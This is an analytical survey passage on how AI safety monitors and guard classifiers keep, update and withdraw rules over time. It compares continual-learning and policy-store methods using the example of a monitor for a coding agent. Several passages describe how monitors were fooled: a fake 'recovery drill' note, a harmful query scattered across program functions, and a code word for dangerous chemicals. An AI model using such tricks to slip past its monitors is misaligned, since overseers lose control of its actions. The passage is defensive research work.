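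They see this as a flaw in projection defences generally. SafeAnchor avoids part of the problem by projecting at every step, which blocks any drift along a fixed set of directions, but those directions go out of date. After three domains, the average cosine between the original directions and the new ones was 0.82, where 1 would mean no change. In the ablation, never updating the directions lowered safety by 5.1 points.

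### Consolidating a recent correction

A correction that looks temporary may turn out to be worth keeping permanently. *LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to make a recent lesson a lasting part of a model's weights. The method trains a chat model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, and treats the resulting change in a LoRA adapter as short-term memory. Long-term memory is the sum of everything the adapter learned before.

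LifeAlign concentrates training on pairs the model hasn't learned well. It multiplies the standard loss for a pair, −log *p*, by (1 − *p*)², where *p* measures how strongly the model has learned to favour the preferred answer. This factor is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 but only 0.01 when *p* is 0.9. LifeAlign also replays pairs from a buffer that drops its oldest contents when full, which risks losing a constraint that was learned in the first month but still applies.

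Next, in the consolidation step, LifeAlign breaks the update into components, keeps the strongest ones that together account for 90% of its squared size, and discards the rest as noise. It then halves the part of the remaining update that lies in the same directions as the stored updates from earlier tasks, and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. LifeAlign adds the result to the long-term weights and to its store of past updates.

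If the only past update lay along (0.6, 0.8), a new update of (2, 1) would have a shared part of (1.2, 1.6) along that direction. Halving the shared part would change the update to (0.8, −0.6) + 0.5 × (1.2, 1.6) = (1.4, 0.2). Li and colleagues describe the shared part as conflicting with earlier knowledge, but it may also agree with that knowledge. The method halves it whether the new update repeats what the model learned earlier or reverses it.

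The LifeAlign paper tested its method on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with six tasks in sequence: following instructions, giving answers that people prefer, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness. A language model graded the answers. The last column gives the average change in score on the first five tasks between when the model learned each one and when it finished the sequence.

| Method | Final average | Change on earlier tasks |
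|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training in sequence | 39.7 | −9.2 |
| EWC | 46.2 | −11.8 |
| O-LoRA | 48.7 | −18.3 |
| Plain replay | 49.1 | −6.7 |
| LifeAlign | 57.4 | +1.3 |
| All six tasks at once | 57.0 | not applicable |

Consolidation mattered more than the new error formula. Consolidation alone gave a final average of 55.6 and kept scores on earlier tasks steady, while the formula alone gave 51.8, and scores on earlier tasks fell by 4.5 points. LifeAlign beat replay by 3.5 points on a Llama model but by only 0.7 on Mistral, where its scores on earlier tasks also fell slightly. These are averages over very different tasks, so a gain in helpfulness could hide a loss in harmlessness.

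LifeAlign consolidates every update as soon as training ends, without checking whether the lesson was right or is likely to last. A monitoring team would want a trial period first. *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes a system that allows one. The user marks each task as permanent or temporary, and a temporary task gets its own network, which the user can later delete or merge into the main one. After deletion, the remaining model is statistically identical to one that never learned the task.

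Adding a network for every temporary task takes a lot of resources, so a team could use adapters instead. With SafeAnchor's settings, an adapter has about 17 million weights, or about 0.25% of the number in a 7-billion-weight model. The team could keep the log exemption in its own adapter until the company drops the build tool, and move the backup ban into the main weights once reviewers have confirmed it.

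### Regions of weights with a guarantee

None of these methods guarantees that an old rule will survive the next update. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) start with a stated property, such as a minimum accuracy on an old task, and look for a region around the current weights where every setting has that property. Later training preserves the property as long as the weights stay inside that region.

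The region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. The method checks a box by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers, which gives the worst output that any weights in the box could produce.

Suppose a monitor flags a backup deletion when 2θ₁ − θ₂ is above zero, and both weights are now 1. If θ₁ is limited to a range of 0.8 to 1.5 and θ₂ to a range of −0.2 to 1.2, the lowest possible value is 2 × 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.4, so the monitor flags the deletion at every setting in this box. If the next round of training proposes (2, 0.5), the method moves the weights to the nearest point in the box, (1.5, 0.5). Reducing the lower limit on θ₁ to 0.5 would break the guarantee, because the lowest possible value would then be −0.2.

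The method searches for a large box because a larger one leaves more room to learn. When there are several old tasks, it computes a box for each and keeps the weights within the region where all the boxes overlap.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained only small networks or small parts of larger ones in their experiments. For handwritten digits, they used two convolutional layers with eight channels each and one dense layer. For photographs, they updated only the classifier on top of a fixed ResNet18, a standard image network. For text, they trained a single linear layer on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a larger, frozen language model produces to represent each passage.

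One of the text tests is fairly close to monitoring. The researchers trained a hate-speech classifier on one collection of comments, then updated it on five others. They could certify a useful minimum accuracy on the original collection, though the limits sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new one. The method should suit probes, which have much the same structure as the classifier. It should be less suited to a guard model with billions of adjustable weights, because the ranges widen from layer to layer. In a deep network, the limits on the early layers can become so tight that those layers are effectively frozen.

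The certificate does not guarantee performance on the new task. In one digit test, a box of allowed weight values chosen only for its size left the network with 20% accuracy on the second task. Using examples from that task to decide which weights needed a wider range raised accuracy to 73%, but a monitoring team rarely has examples of future corrections.

The certificate also covers only cases drawn from the same source as the test examples, so it doesn't cover a new style of jailbreak. It also requires many test examples. With *N* examples and 95% confidence, the method must lower the accuracy it certifies by √(ln 20 / (2*N*)). That margin is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 examples but 35 points for twelve. Even if every setting in the box got all twelve backup examples right, the team could certify only 65% accuracy on backup deletions.

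### Taking a correction out again

An adapter is easy to delete if the team has kept it separate from the main weights. Wang and colleagues suggest merging adapters into those weights to save memory. The team can undo a merge by subtracting the adapter, but only if it still has a copy. Later adapters may also depend on the one being removed, because they were trained while it was active.

This problem is worse in the older designs. In PackNet, every later task uses the weights assigned to earlier tasks, so clearing the second task's weights would damage the third and fourth. In a progressive network, later columns take inputs from earlier ones. A team that expects to remove a temporary fix should switch off that fix's adapter while training the durable corrections, so that none of them depends on it.

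Outdated protected directions are much harder to remove, because SafeAnchor derives them from all its safety examples together and keeps no record of which directions belong to which rule. After the contract with the code-review service, training on examples of approved uploads would push the monitor's weights along directions used by the old ban, and the projection would remove much of that change. If the 200 test cases still included uploads labelled as violations, they could also trigger a replay of the old rule, much as an outdated test would in Sangfor's system. LifeAlign would apply the reversal at about half strength.

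To withdraw the ban from SafeAnchor, the team would have to correct the ban's examples in both the calibration set and the test, then measure the directions again without merging in the old ones. The merge gives most weight to directions that appear in both the old and new sets. It treats a direction found only in the old set the same way whether it belongs to an outdated ban or to a lasting rule that the latest measurement missed.

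Researchers have also studied how to remove a correction after it has been trained into shared weights. *Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning* (2025) aims to forget whole tasks exactly while retaining the others and limiting memory use. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) provides a weaker, statistical guarantee of forgetting by updating the model to remove a task's influence and then adding random noise to the weights. In a monitor, that noise could change verdicts unrelated to the withdrawn correction.

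Certified boxes are easier to manage if the team keeps a separate one for each rule. The published algorithm stores only their overlap, but with separate boxes the team could delete the one for the old ban on code sharing. The current weights would still lie inside the other boxes, so those guarantees would hold, and training could reach weights that only the deleted box had excluded. Reviewers would still have to teach the monitor the new policy, as they would after removing an EWC penalty.

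## Keeping each policy as a separate entry that can be edited

A rule that a monitor learns through training shares its weights with other rules, which is why the company in the example has trouble withdrawing its ban on sharing source code. If each rule has its own entry in a document or store outside the network, the team can find the ban by name and change or delete it. The ban on deleting backups stays in the store however rarely it applies, because only an edit can remove it. The hard part is getting the classifier to follow the edited entry instead of what it learned before.

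### Training data written from a list of rules

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, writes the rules for some of its monitors in a list it calls a constitution. The monitors look for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The list names forbidden kinds of content, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted kinds, such as explaining high-school chemistry. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the list becomes a classifier:

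1. A language model without safety training writes questions for the categories on the list, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out accidental refusals.
2. The team adds variety by translating and rephrasing these examples and applying known jailbreak techniques.
3. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new attacks.
4. The team adds harmless text from other sources and trains two classifiers, one for the user's message and one for the chatbot's reply.

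The rules still end up in the classifier's weights, but the team can retrain the classifier from the written rules at any time. This method suits rules that rarely apply. The coding monitor's reviewers collected only a dozen examples of forbidden backup deletions, but a language model could produce a thousand from one written line.

To withdraw the code-sharing ban, the team would edit the list, regenerate the data and train a new classifier from the base model. Deleting the ban alone may not be enough, because uploads to the code-review service still look much like leaks. The team should also add those uploads to the permitted list. Sharma and colleagues say that specifying permitted content is essential for limiting needless refusals.

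Data that doesn't come from the list can still bring back an old ruling. The harmless text in the fourth step, for example, might include something the company has just banned. Roblox's guard model has a similar weakness. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave Roblox's policy document to a language model that wrote test prompts, and other models labelled the resulting conversations. But they also trained the guard model on three public datasets with their original labels, which editing Roblox's policy wouldn't change.

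Regenerating the data also loses any correction that nobody wrote down. Suppose a reviewer relabels a case in which a fake "recovery drill" note fooled the coding monitor. That example disappears with the old training set unless the team saved it separately or described the trick in a written rule. Some systems draft such rules from user reports, but here a person has to write them.

Other corrections can't be made by editing a list of content. Attackers got past the 2025 design by scattering a harmful question across the functions of a computer program, or by telling the chatbot to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The list already forbade the content, but the classifier for replies wasn't given the message that set up the code word, so rewording the list would not have helped. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, fixed this with a classifier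 that evaluates the message and the reply together. They still generate its training data from a constitution.

In the final version of the system, a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic, and people paid to attack it found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts against the earlier design. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would have exposed about four, so the new design is probably an improvement, but the numbers are small.

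Cunningham and colleagues trained a similar probe on scores from a larger classifier. A probe trained this way could also keep applying an old rule, because it would learn the rule from a classifier that predates the edit. Cunningham and colleagues found that labels taken directly from the data generator worked about as well, so a team that has just withdrawn a rule could use those instead.

### Running old attacks against a new version

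Retraining from the base model can undo any earlier fix, even one whose rule is still on the list. Both papers include a partial check for this.

Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the queries from their testing programme against several systems. A chatbot with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to about 14%. The classifiers that the testers originally faced reduced this to 0.5%. Improved classifiers reduced it further while wrongly refusing only about 1.7% of ordinary traffic, compared with 44% for the original classifiers.

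This is good evidence that the new version kept most of what the old one could do. It is weaker evidence about old failures, because only about one in 200 sampled queries had gotten past the old version. Sharma and colleagues also note that nobody wrote these attacks to target the improved classifiers.

The 2026 test used about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work was never in the training data, so the classifiers couldn't score well by memorizing attacks. However, the test measures how they handle unfamiliar attackers, not whether particular corrections survived. Both papers report only averages, which can hide the loss of a rare rule, as SafeAnchor's safety score can, so a monitoring team should record results for each rule separately.

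### A subspace for each policy

*PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stores each policy in a form that the classifier uses directly when it judges a case. Its guard model, built on the small language model Qwen2.5-3B, reads a user's question together with a chatbot's answer. Each entry in the model's memory, called a slot, contains the text of one policy and a low-rank subspace, defined by eight perpendicular directions in a 256-dimensional space.

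To create a slot, the model reads the policy and turns it into a list of numbers, and a small network called a compiler converts that list into the eight directions. To judge a case, the model turns the question and answer into a vector *z* of length 1 in the same space. The score for a policy is the squared length of the part of *z* that lies in its subspace:

score = (*u*₁·*z*)² + (*u*₂·*z*)² + … + (*u*₈·*z*)²

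The *u*'s are the slot's directions. The score is 0 if the case is perpendicular to all of them and 1 if it lies entirely within the subspace.

Suppose a coding monitor used only four dimensions, with two directions per slot. The backup ban has the first two axes and the code-sharing ban has the last two. The agent deletes an old backup folder, which the model represents as *z* = (0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1). The backup ban scores 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74, and the code-sharing ban scores 0.5² + 0.1² = 0.26.

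The model then reduces all the scores to seven numbers, including the highest score, the average and the gap between the top two. It bases its verdict on these numbers alone. Reviewers can also use the separate scores to see which policy the case probably broke.

During training, labelled examples pull each unsafe case towards the slots of the policies it violates, while a penalty pushes the slots apart. The slots can't always be fully separated. The experiments used up to 77 policies, which need 616 directions at eight per slot, but a 256-dimensional space has room for only 32 such slots without overlap. Performance fell when Bei and colleagues gave each slot 32 directions. A team should therefore assign slots to policies rather than to its thousands of individual corrections.

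On five benchmarks of harmful content, one shared model reached an average F1 of 0.880 for detecting unsafe answers, and separate models for each benchmark reached 0.887. WildGuard, the best existing guard model in the comparison, reached 0.863. PolicyMem's small lead may not be due to the slots, because it was trained on all five benchmarks' training data, while the existing guard models were tested as published.

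### Adding a slot and retraining the encoder

Suppose the team adds a ban on sharing passwords to the four-dimensional monitor, and the new slot has the second and third axes. The deleted backup folder scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 on this slot, and its other scores remain 0.74 and 0.26. Each score depends only on the case and one slot, so adding or deleting other slots can't affect it.

However, a new policy could still change the verdict in an unrelated borderline case. The second-highest score has risen from 0.26 to 0.5, which halves the gap between the top two scores and changes three of the seven numbers used to reach the verdict.

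Retraining the encoder, the part of the model that turns text into vectors, has a much wider effect because every case and every policy passes through it. Suppose an update changes the vector for the same backup deletion to (0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.1). The backup ban's score falls from 0.74 to 0.5 and the code-sharing ban's score rises from 0.26 to 0.5, although nobody edited either slot. In practice the slots change too, because the model recomputes them from the policy texts.

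Bei and colleagues prove that a policy's score can't change by more than *d* + √(1 − *c*²), where *c* is the dot product of the old and new case vectors and *d* measures how far the slot has moved. In the example, *c* = 0.96 and *d* = 0, so the limit is 0.28, and the actual change was 0.24. A team could use the formula after an update to find cases where the wrong policy might now rank first.

### Adding five sets of policies in turn

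Adding a policy combines both operations. The model first creates a slot from the policy's text, leaving everything else unchanged. It then trains on labelled examples of the new policy, mixed with stored examples of older ones, and recomputes all the slots.

Bei and colleagues tested this by adding the policies of the five benchmarks one set at a time, increasing the memory from 14 slots to 77. After the last update, the F1 scores for detecting unsafe answers on the four earlier sets were on average 1.6% lower than just after the model learned each set.

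This is very little forgetting, but the slots may not be the reason. Every update after the first also included rehearsal on old examples, and rehearsal alone had worked well for chat models in *Unforgotten Safety*. Bei and colleagues don't report results for a run without the old examples or for an ordinary guard model trained on the same mixture. They also report only one order of the sets.

A separate test of the first step used Aegis 2.0, a benchmark with 20 policies. With slots made from the policy texts and no labelled examples, the model's detection score was 92% of what it achieved when it trained on all the sets together. This would be very useful for a team that has just written a new rule.

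The slots were much worse at identifying which policy a case had broken. They scored 0.271 on a scale where 1 means the model always ranks the right policies first. With 50 labelled examples per policy, or up to 1,000 in total, they reached 93% of the score from joint training.

Another experiment suggests why detection started so high. Bei and colleagues trained the model on four of the five sets, gave it no slots for the fifth, and scored each answer by its best match among the remaining slots. On average, an unsafe answer from the fifth set scored higher than a safe one 93.0% of the time, compared with 95.8% when the model had training and slots for all five. Policies about harmful content overlap so much that the old slots catch most violations of the new ones. Much of the 92% may therefore come from existing slots.

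The same overlap would make a policy harder to withdraw. If the company deletes the code-sharing slot, an upload to the review service no longer gets a score for that ban, but it may still score highly on the password-sharing ban or a general rule about data leaks. The encoder has also learned from past examples to place uploads near the forbidden directions. Bei and colleagues prove that deletion leaves the other scores unchanged, but they don't test whether the model then allows what the deleted policy used to forbid.

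The team would also have to remove the ban's examples from the stored data, as with any form of rehearsal. This memory also has no obvious way to store an exemption, because a high score always counts as evidence of a violation. To exempt the harmless log format, the team would have to write it into the text of whichever policy it keeps triggering, then train on examples of that format.

### Changing old rulings instead of rules

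Moderators at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, which runs a large social network, deal with policies that keep changing while the posts stay much the same. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, built a system for them called CaseLaw that stores past rulings instead of policies. It judges a new post in four steps:

1. A language model, which never changes after its initial training, extracts the most suspicious quotations, the main claim, the topic and the style of expression.
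2. A second fixed model turns these into a vector.
3. The system finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 past cases.
4. Each of those cases votes for its own label, but only if it is similar enough to the new post. The label with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough, the post goes to a person.

Each case has its own similarity threshold. A case whose risk is only implied gets a higher threshold, so it votes only on very close matches.

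When the policy changes, moderators relabel the affected cases and leave both models unchanged. Suppose a coding monitor works this way and the agent uploads code to the newly approved service. Nine past cases are similar enough to count as votes. Six are uploads labelled as violations under the old ban, and three are labelled acceptable. Before any relabelling, the monitor flags the upload by six votes to three. If the team has relabelled four of the six violations as acceptable, the monitor allows the upload by seven to two. If the team has found and relabelled only one, the monitor still flags it by five to four.

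Lu and colleagues simulated a policy change with 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which expert moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. Content-safety experts then wrote exemptions, such as one for posts that only explain the law, and these changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The researchers kept 5,000 posts for testing. For each method, the table gives the percentage of test posts labelled correctly at each risk level, averaged over the four levels.

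| Method | Original policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw, with relabelled cases | 83.9 | 82.8 |
| Class-RAG (a fine-tuned model that also reads similar cases) | 78.6 | 66.1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 76.6 | 65.6 |
| Language model shown cases with their old labels | 64.9 | 53.8 |
| Language model given the policy and no cases | 49.8 | 46.1 |

CaseLaw lost about one point, while the language model that was still given the old labels lost eleven. This comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of relabelling, because the two methods also make decisions differently. CaseLaw with its old labels would have been a better control. Lu and colleagues also don't say whether they retrained the fine-tuned model or updated Class-RAG's library, so those methods may have had no chance to learn the new policy.

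The paper doesn't give a separate score for the posts whose labels changed, which would show directly whether CaseLaw had dropped its old rulings. As a rough estimate, if a fifth of the test posts changed and CaseLaw got 83.9% of the others right, it must have got about 78% of the changed posts right to average 82.8%. So it probably dropped most of the old rulings, though perhaps less reliably than it handled the other posts.

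The experiment also started with expert labels for every affected post. In everyday use, moderators would have to find those cases among thousands of others. They search for relevant keywords and for cases similar to a batch of examples, then check the results by hand. Lu and colleagues don't report how many affected cases this search misses, and in the upload example a few missed cases determine the verdict.

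Relabelling also can't separate two cases that the fixed models represent in nearly the same way. An approved upload and a leak might differ only in the address that receives the code. If the first model leaves out the address, the two cases will have the same neighbours and get the same verdict, whatever labels those neighbours have.

Uncommon labels are at a disadvantage too. When the most common label in the library had eight times as many cases as the rarest, the percentage of correct rulings for the label with the lowest score fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. When near-duplicates made up three quarters of the library, average F1 fell from 83.8 to 69.5. The coding monitor's team should therefore store a few distinct examples of the harmless log format, not every log file that set off a false alarm, and collect more varied examples of forbidden backup deletions.

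### Reading the policy at the moment of judgment

A language model can also read the current policy every time it judges a case, so an edit takes effect immediately. In Xiaohongshu's test, the model that did this without example cases was the least accurate. One likely reason is that a general-purpose model has already learned a standard of harm in training and doesn't follow the policy closely enough.

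In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a 9-billion-weight model of the same name to follow whatever written policy it is given. The model takes a policy and a piece of content, then outputs 1 or 0 for whether the content violates the policy. The researchers deliberately paired the same post with a strict policy that forbids it and with a lenient one that allows it, so the model can't get both right without reading the policy.

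They wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or more lenient versions for each of seven subjects, including hate speech and self-harm. For some subjects they also made versions with tiny changes, such as removing one group from a hate-speech policy's list of protected groups.

This works only if each policy gives a clear answer for every post. To find unclear wording, they had a language model paraphrase each policy and an automated system label the same posts under both versions. People reviewed only the posts whose labels differed, and revised the policy until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. A monitoring team could use this method to test a new rule before it goes live. If "sharing source code outside the company" and a paraphrase of it lead to different labels on old cases, the rule needs clearer wording.

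The tests used posts and versions of policies that CoPE had not seen in training. CoPE scored an F1 of 91 on hate speech, compared with 87 for GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024. The two tied at 88 on self-harm. CoPE was weakest on harassment, where it scored 73 and GPT-4o scored 30.

These results show that CoPE can apply an unfamiliar policy, but Chakrabarti and colleagues didn't test what happens when someone edits a policy already in use. A model can ignore an edit and still score well on average. If the edit affects one post in ten, the model still gets the other nine right. A better test would use only the posts whose correct label changes and count how many of the model's verdicts change to match. CoPE's training data already contain many such posts, so the test would be easy to run.

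A monitor also has to follow many rules at once, while each of CoPE's policies covers one subject. Bei and colleagues gave a language model a list of policies and asked which one each unsafe answer had broken. Shuffling the list changed the model's first choice in 28.3% of cases. This fell to 5.5% when the model read each policy separately, and to zero with PolicyMem's fixed slots. Adding a rule to a long prompt could therefore change how the monitor applies its other rules. Reading each rule separately reduces the problem, but a monitor with 77 rules would have to read every case 77 times.

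CoPE's policies also cover only what the text contains, not outside facts or the writer's intentions. The ban on deleting backups "without a person's approval" would therefore work only if the approval appeared in the record the monitor reads. The rule for the review service is easier to write this way, because the team can name the approved address in the policy and remove it on the day the contract ends.

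## Turning user reports into rules that must earn trust

In PolicyMem, CaseLaw and CoPE, people write the policies or relabel the old cases. But users notice many mistakes that those people never see. A system that automatically turns users' reports into rules needs a way to decide how much to trust each rule.

*AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard for agents that writes its own rules without user reports. The guard stores short safety checks, such as making sure moving a file won't overwrite another one. When the agent proposes an action, one copy of a language model retrieves the checks from similar actions and revises, merges or adds to them. Another copy carries out the checks, sometimes with software tools, and deletes any it considers redundant, wrong or an obstacle to legitimate work.

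The memory helped a weak model most. In a test of safety rules for web agents, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 67.9% without a memory to 84.1% with one that kept changing during the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 95.6% to 99.1%. GPT-4o-mini's results also varied by about eight points around the average, depending on the order of the cases.

AGrail keeps no record of how often a check has been right, so one bad judgement can delete a check that has worked for months. In the coding monitor, such a judgement could remove the ban on deleting backups the first time the ban blocks the agent.

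### How LiSA writes its rules

Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, added user reports and a count of the evidence for each rule. Their guard model is a general-purpose language model that decides whether to allow or refuse an action, and its weights never change. The system works in daily rounds:

1. The guard model judges the day's cases, and users report mistakes along with the label they think is right.
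2. In the evening, a larger language model reads the new reports and writes up to three broad rules, each of which recommends allowing or refusing something.
3. The system groups broad rules that have similar wording. It keeps the most typical wording in each group and adds up the group's evidence.
4. It also groups all the cases reported so far. Where similar cases have different labels, it writes narrow rules listing the details that differ between the allowed cases and the refused ones.
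5. The next day, the guard model sees up to two broad rules, two narrow rules and five past cases that resemble the one it is judging. If the system finds no usable rule, the guard model decides alone.

In one simulation, for example, the system turned user reports into a broad rule that people in confidential jobs may share public information. Other cases involved telling someone that a friend had attended a lecture. This was acceptable for an ordinary public talk but not for a meeting of a fringe group, so the system wrote a narrow rule for each kind of event.

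The system rebuilds its rule set every evening instead of just adding to it, because a new report can show that an old rule is too broad or duplicates another. This takes little compute, since each report uses about 2,700 tokens on the larger model and no training takes place.

### The trust score

Relevant narrow rules always reach the guard model, but a broad rule must first pass a test. LiSA counts the cases that support the rule, *s*, and the cases that contradict it, *c*. It initially treats every value of the rule's true accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so the counts give a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*) distribution for that accuracy. The trust score is the value that the true accuracy has only a small probability, δ, of falling below.

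Without contradictions, the probability that the accuracy lies below *x* is *x*^(*s*+1). Setting this equal to δ gives a score of δ^(1/(*s*+1)). Kim and colleagues used δ = 0.05 and required a score of at least 0.55. The table also shows the scores for a less cautious δ = 0.1.

| Supports, with no contradictions | Score at δ = 0.05 | Score at δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
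| 5 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

At the settings used, a rule needs five supports if it has no contradictions, seven if it has one, and fifteen if it has five. Simple accuracy would give an uncontradicted rule the same perfect score whether it had one support or fifty.

The formal guarantee is weak. Kim and colleagues prove that a rule that passes has an expected error of at most (1 − 0.55) + 0.05, or 50%. Most rules should do much better. For instance, a rule with five supports and no contradictions has an expected error of one in seven.

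### Results over ten simulated days

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on three collections of written scenarios. PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+ cover whether sharing certain information is appropriate, while AgentHarm contains harmful requests to agents. The guard model judged 50 cases a day for ten days, or 60 a day for five days with AgentHarm. Each evening it received the correct label for every case it had misjudged, and the researchers then tested it on cases it never learned from.

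They used two small models as guards, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, with five random seeds each. LiSA did best on all three collections with both models. The table gives Gemini's F1 scores on the last day, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the two labels and the three collections. In the noisy runs, the researchers flipped the labels of 10% or 20% of the reports.

| Method | Correct reports | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
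|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| AGrail, adapted to use reports | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Synapse (shows similar past cases) | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| ReasoningBank (broad rules only, no trust score) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

Using broad rules alone was the best alternative when the reports were correct, but it lost most of its advantage when a fifth of them were wrong, because one bad report can become a rule that affects many later cases.

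The trust score helped LiSA mainly when some reports were wrong. With correct reports, removing it lowered LiSA's score only from 0.962 to 0.959, while removing the narrow rules lowered it to 0.931. With 20% of labels flipped, removing the trust score lowered the result from 0.917 to 0.854, about the same as ReasoningBank. Replacing the trust score with simple accuracy gave 0.883, so the number of cases supporting a rule matters as well as the share that support it.

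LiSA's score also depends on how well the rules are written. When Flash-Lite wrote them instead of the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, LiSA scored 0.915 even with correct reports, lower than ReasoningBank scored with the larger model.

These scenarios are much shorter than an agent's full run, so the scores may not carry over to a coding monitor. The counting would work the same way, with the same faults, on any input.

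### What the counts leave out

A rule's starting counts come from all the reports made on the day it is written, including those on other subjects. If nine developers report false alarms on the same day, every rule written that evening to allow something starts with nine supports and no contradictions. This gives it a score of 0.74, so it takes effect the next morning, even if only one of the nine reports was relevant to it.

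The counts can also include the same report more than once. A day's reports can produce three rules, each credited with all of those reports, and the system adds the counts if the rules later merge. This probably explains why the rule about sharing public information had 170 supports, even though the longest simulation had only 500 cases and only mistakes produced reports.

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar bug in IBM's agent memory, which writes short lessons after each task and merges duplicates. The language model sometimes listed the same lesson twice in one merge, and the software counted it twice. IBM now requires the total support after merging to equal the number of original lessons, a check that LiSA would fail.

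LiSA also gives a rule no credit when it leads to a correct verdict, because nobody reports correct verdicts. Suppose the guard model always follows a rule that is right 95% of the time. Every hundred uses then add five contradictions and no supports. A rule with 50 supports would drop out at its 28th contradiction, after about 560 uses, despite still being 95% accurate. A rule that rarely applies could be wrong half the time and last for years. The simulations were too short to show this, but a team could correct it by having reviewers check a random sample of verdicts, including those nobody complained about.

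### Rare rules have to wait

A threshold of five supports suits the monitor's everyday mistakes but not its rule against deleting backups, which applies about twice a year. Even if the monitor missed every deletion and someone always reported the loss, the rule would take two and a half years and five deleted backups to reach the threshold. Unrelated reports might happen to get it there sooner.

IBM's results suggest that lessons from a single event can be valuable. Jayaram and colleagues tested the memory on AppWorld, a set of simulated office and household tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of the tasks without a memory, 82.7% with twelve condensed rules and 89.3% with the full set of 191. Of the full set, 144 rules each came from a single lesson, and a threshold like LiSA's would have withheld them. But a weaker model did better with about 29 selected rules than with its full set of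 199, so giving the guard model every rule isn't always best.

LiSA allows separate thresholds for rules that refuse and rules that allow. With a threshold of 0.2 for refusals, one missed backup deletion would activate a rule. A threshold of 0.8 for permissions would require thirteen supporting cases and no contradictions. Kim and colleagues did not show that separate thresholds work in practice, because most of their surviving rules had very high scores within a few days. For the backup ban, it would be simpler for the operator to write the policy directly and exempt it from the test.

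### Reversing a rule with fifty supports

No correct label changed during the simulations, so they don't test whether LiSA can drop an outdated rule. The formula gives some idea. This table shows how many contradictions it takes to push a rule's score below 0.55:

| Supports before the change | Contradiction that retires the rule |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1st |
| 10 | 3rd |
| 20 | 9th |
| 50 | 28th |
| 100 | 63rd |

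Suppose the coding monitor's ban on sharing source code has 50 supports when the company decides to make all its code public. The monitor keeps flagging uploads, and developers have to report 28 of them before it drops the ban. If they report half of the false alarms, the monitor will have flagged about 56 permitted uploads by then. The rule about public information, which has 170 supports and two contradictions, would need more than 110 further contradictions to be dropped.

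The verdicts could change earlier, because the reports would also produce a new rule that allows uploads, and that rule could pass the test after five supports. If every report supports the new rule and contradicts the old one, the new rule has the higher score from the tenth report onward, and LiSA prompts the guard model to favour rules with higher scores. But once the guard model starts allowing uploads, the reports stop. The old ban then stays at about ten contradictions, well short of 28, and the guard model still receives both rules.

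Other parts of the system also slow the change. Most of the five similar cases shown to the guard model will have the old label. The old and new rules might even merge, since their wording is similar and the published procedure doesn't say that rules with opposite labels must stay separate. Reports in favour of the new policy would then count as support for whichever wording survived, which could be the old ban.

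LiSA should handle an exception better than a complete reversal. A narrow rule can allow uploads only to the code-review service if the record of each case includes the address. When all the code becomes public, only the date separates cases with old labels from those with new ones. The system would still write narrow rules for this group of cases, based on whatever details happened to differ, and narrow rules don't have to pass the test.

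In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of inertia in language models that store shortcuts for answering questions. They changed the facts behind the shortcuts and compared several ways of deciding when to discard one. Two common methods count successes and failures, so a shortcut with many past successes can fail for a long time before its record looks bad. By the end of the test, these methods had left about half of 156 outdated shortcuts in use, and they took roughly 4,000 uses on average to discard one.

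A method that looks for a change in the failure rate left only 2% of the rules in use and needed 67 uses on average to retire one. Each failure raises a rule's score and each success lowers it, but the score can't go below zero, so past successes don't accumulate. The weights depend on the change the team wants to detect. To detect a rise in failures from 5% to 25%, a failure should count about seven times as much as a success. If a failure adds seven points, a success subtracts one, and the limit is 35, five failures in a row would retire a rule whether it had 50 past successes or 5,000.

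Retiring shortcuts quickly can also reduce accuracy. One test used real edits to Wikidata, which changed only a few percent of most shortcuts' answers each year. The counting methods left more outdated shortcuts in use than a stricter system did, but were 3.5 points more accurate. A slightly outdated shortcut was still better than working out each answer again. The method also requires data on successes, which LiSA's reports don't include. Zhou and colleagues checked a random 10% of uses against known answers.

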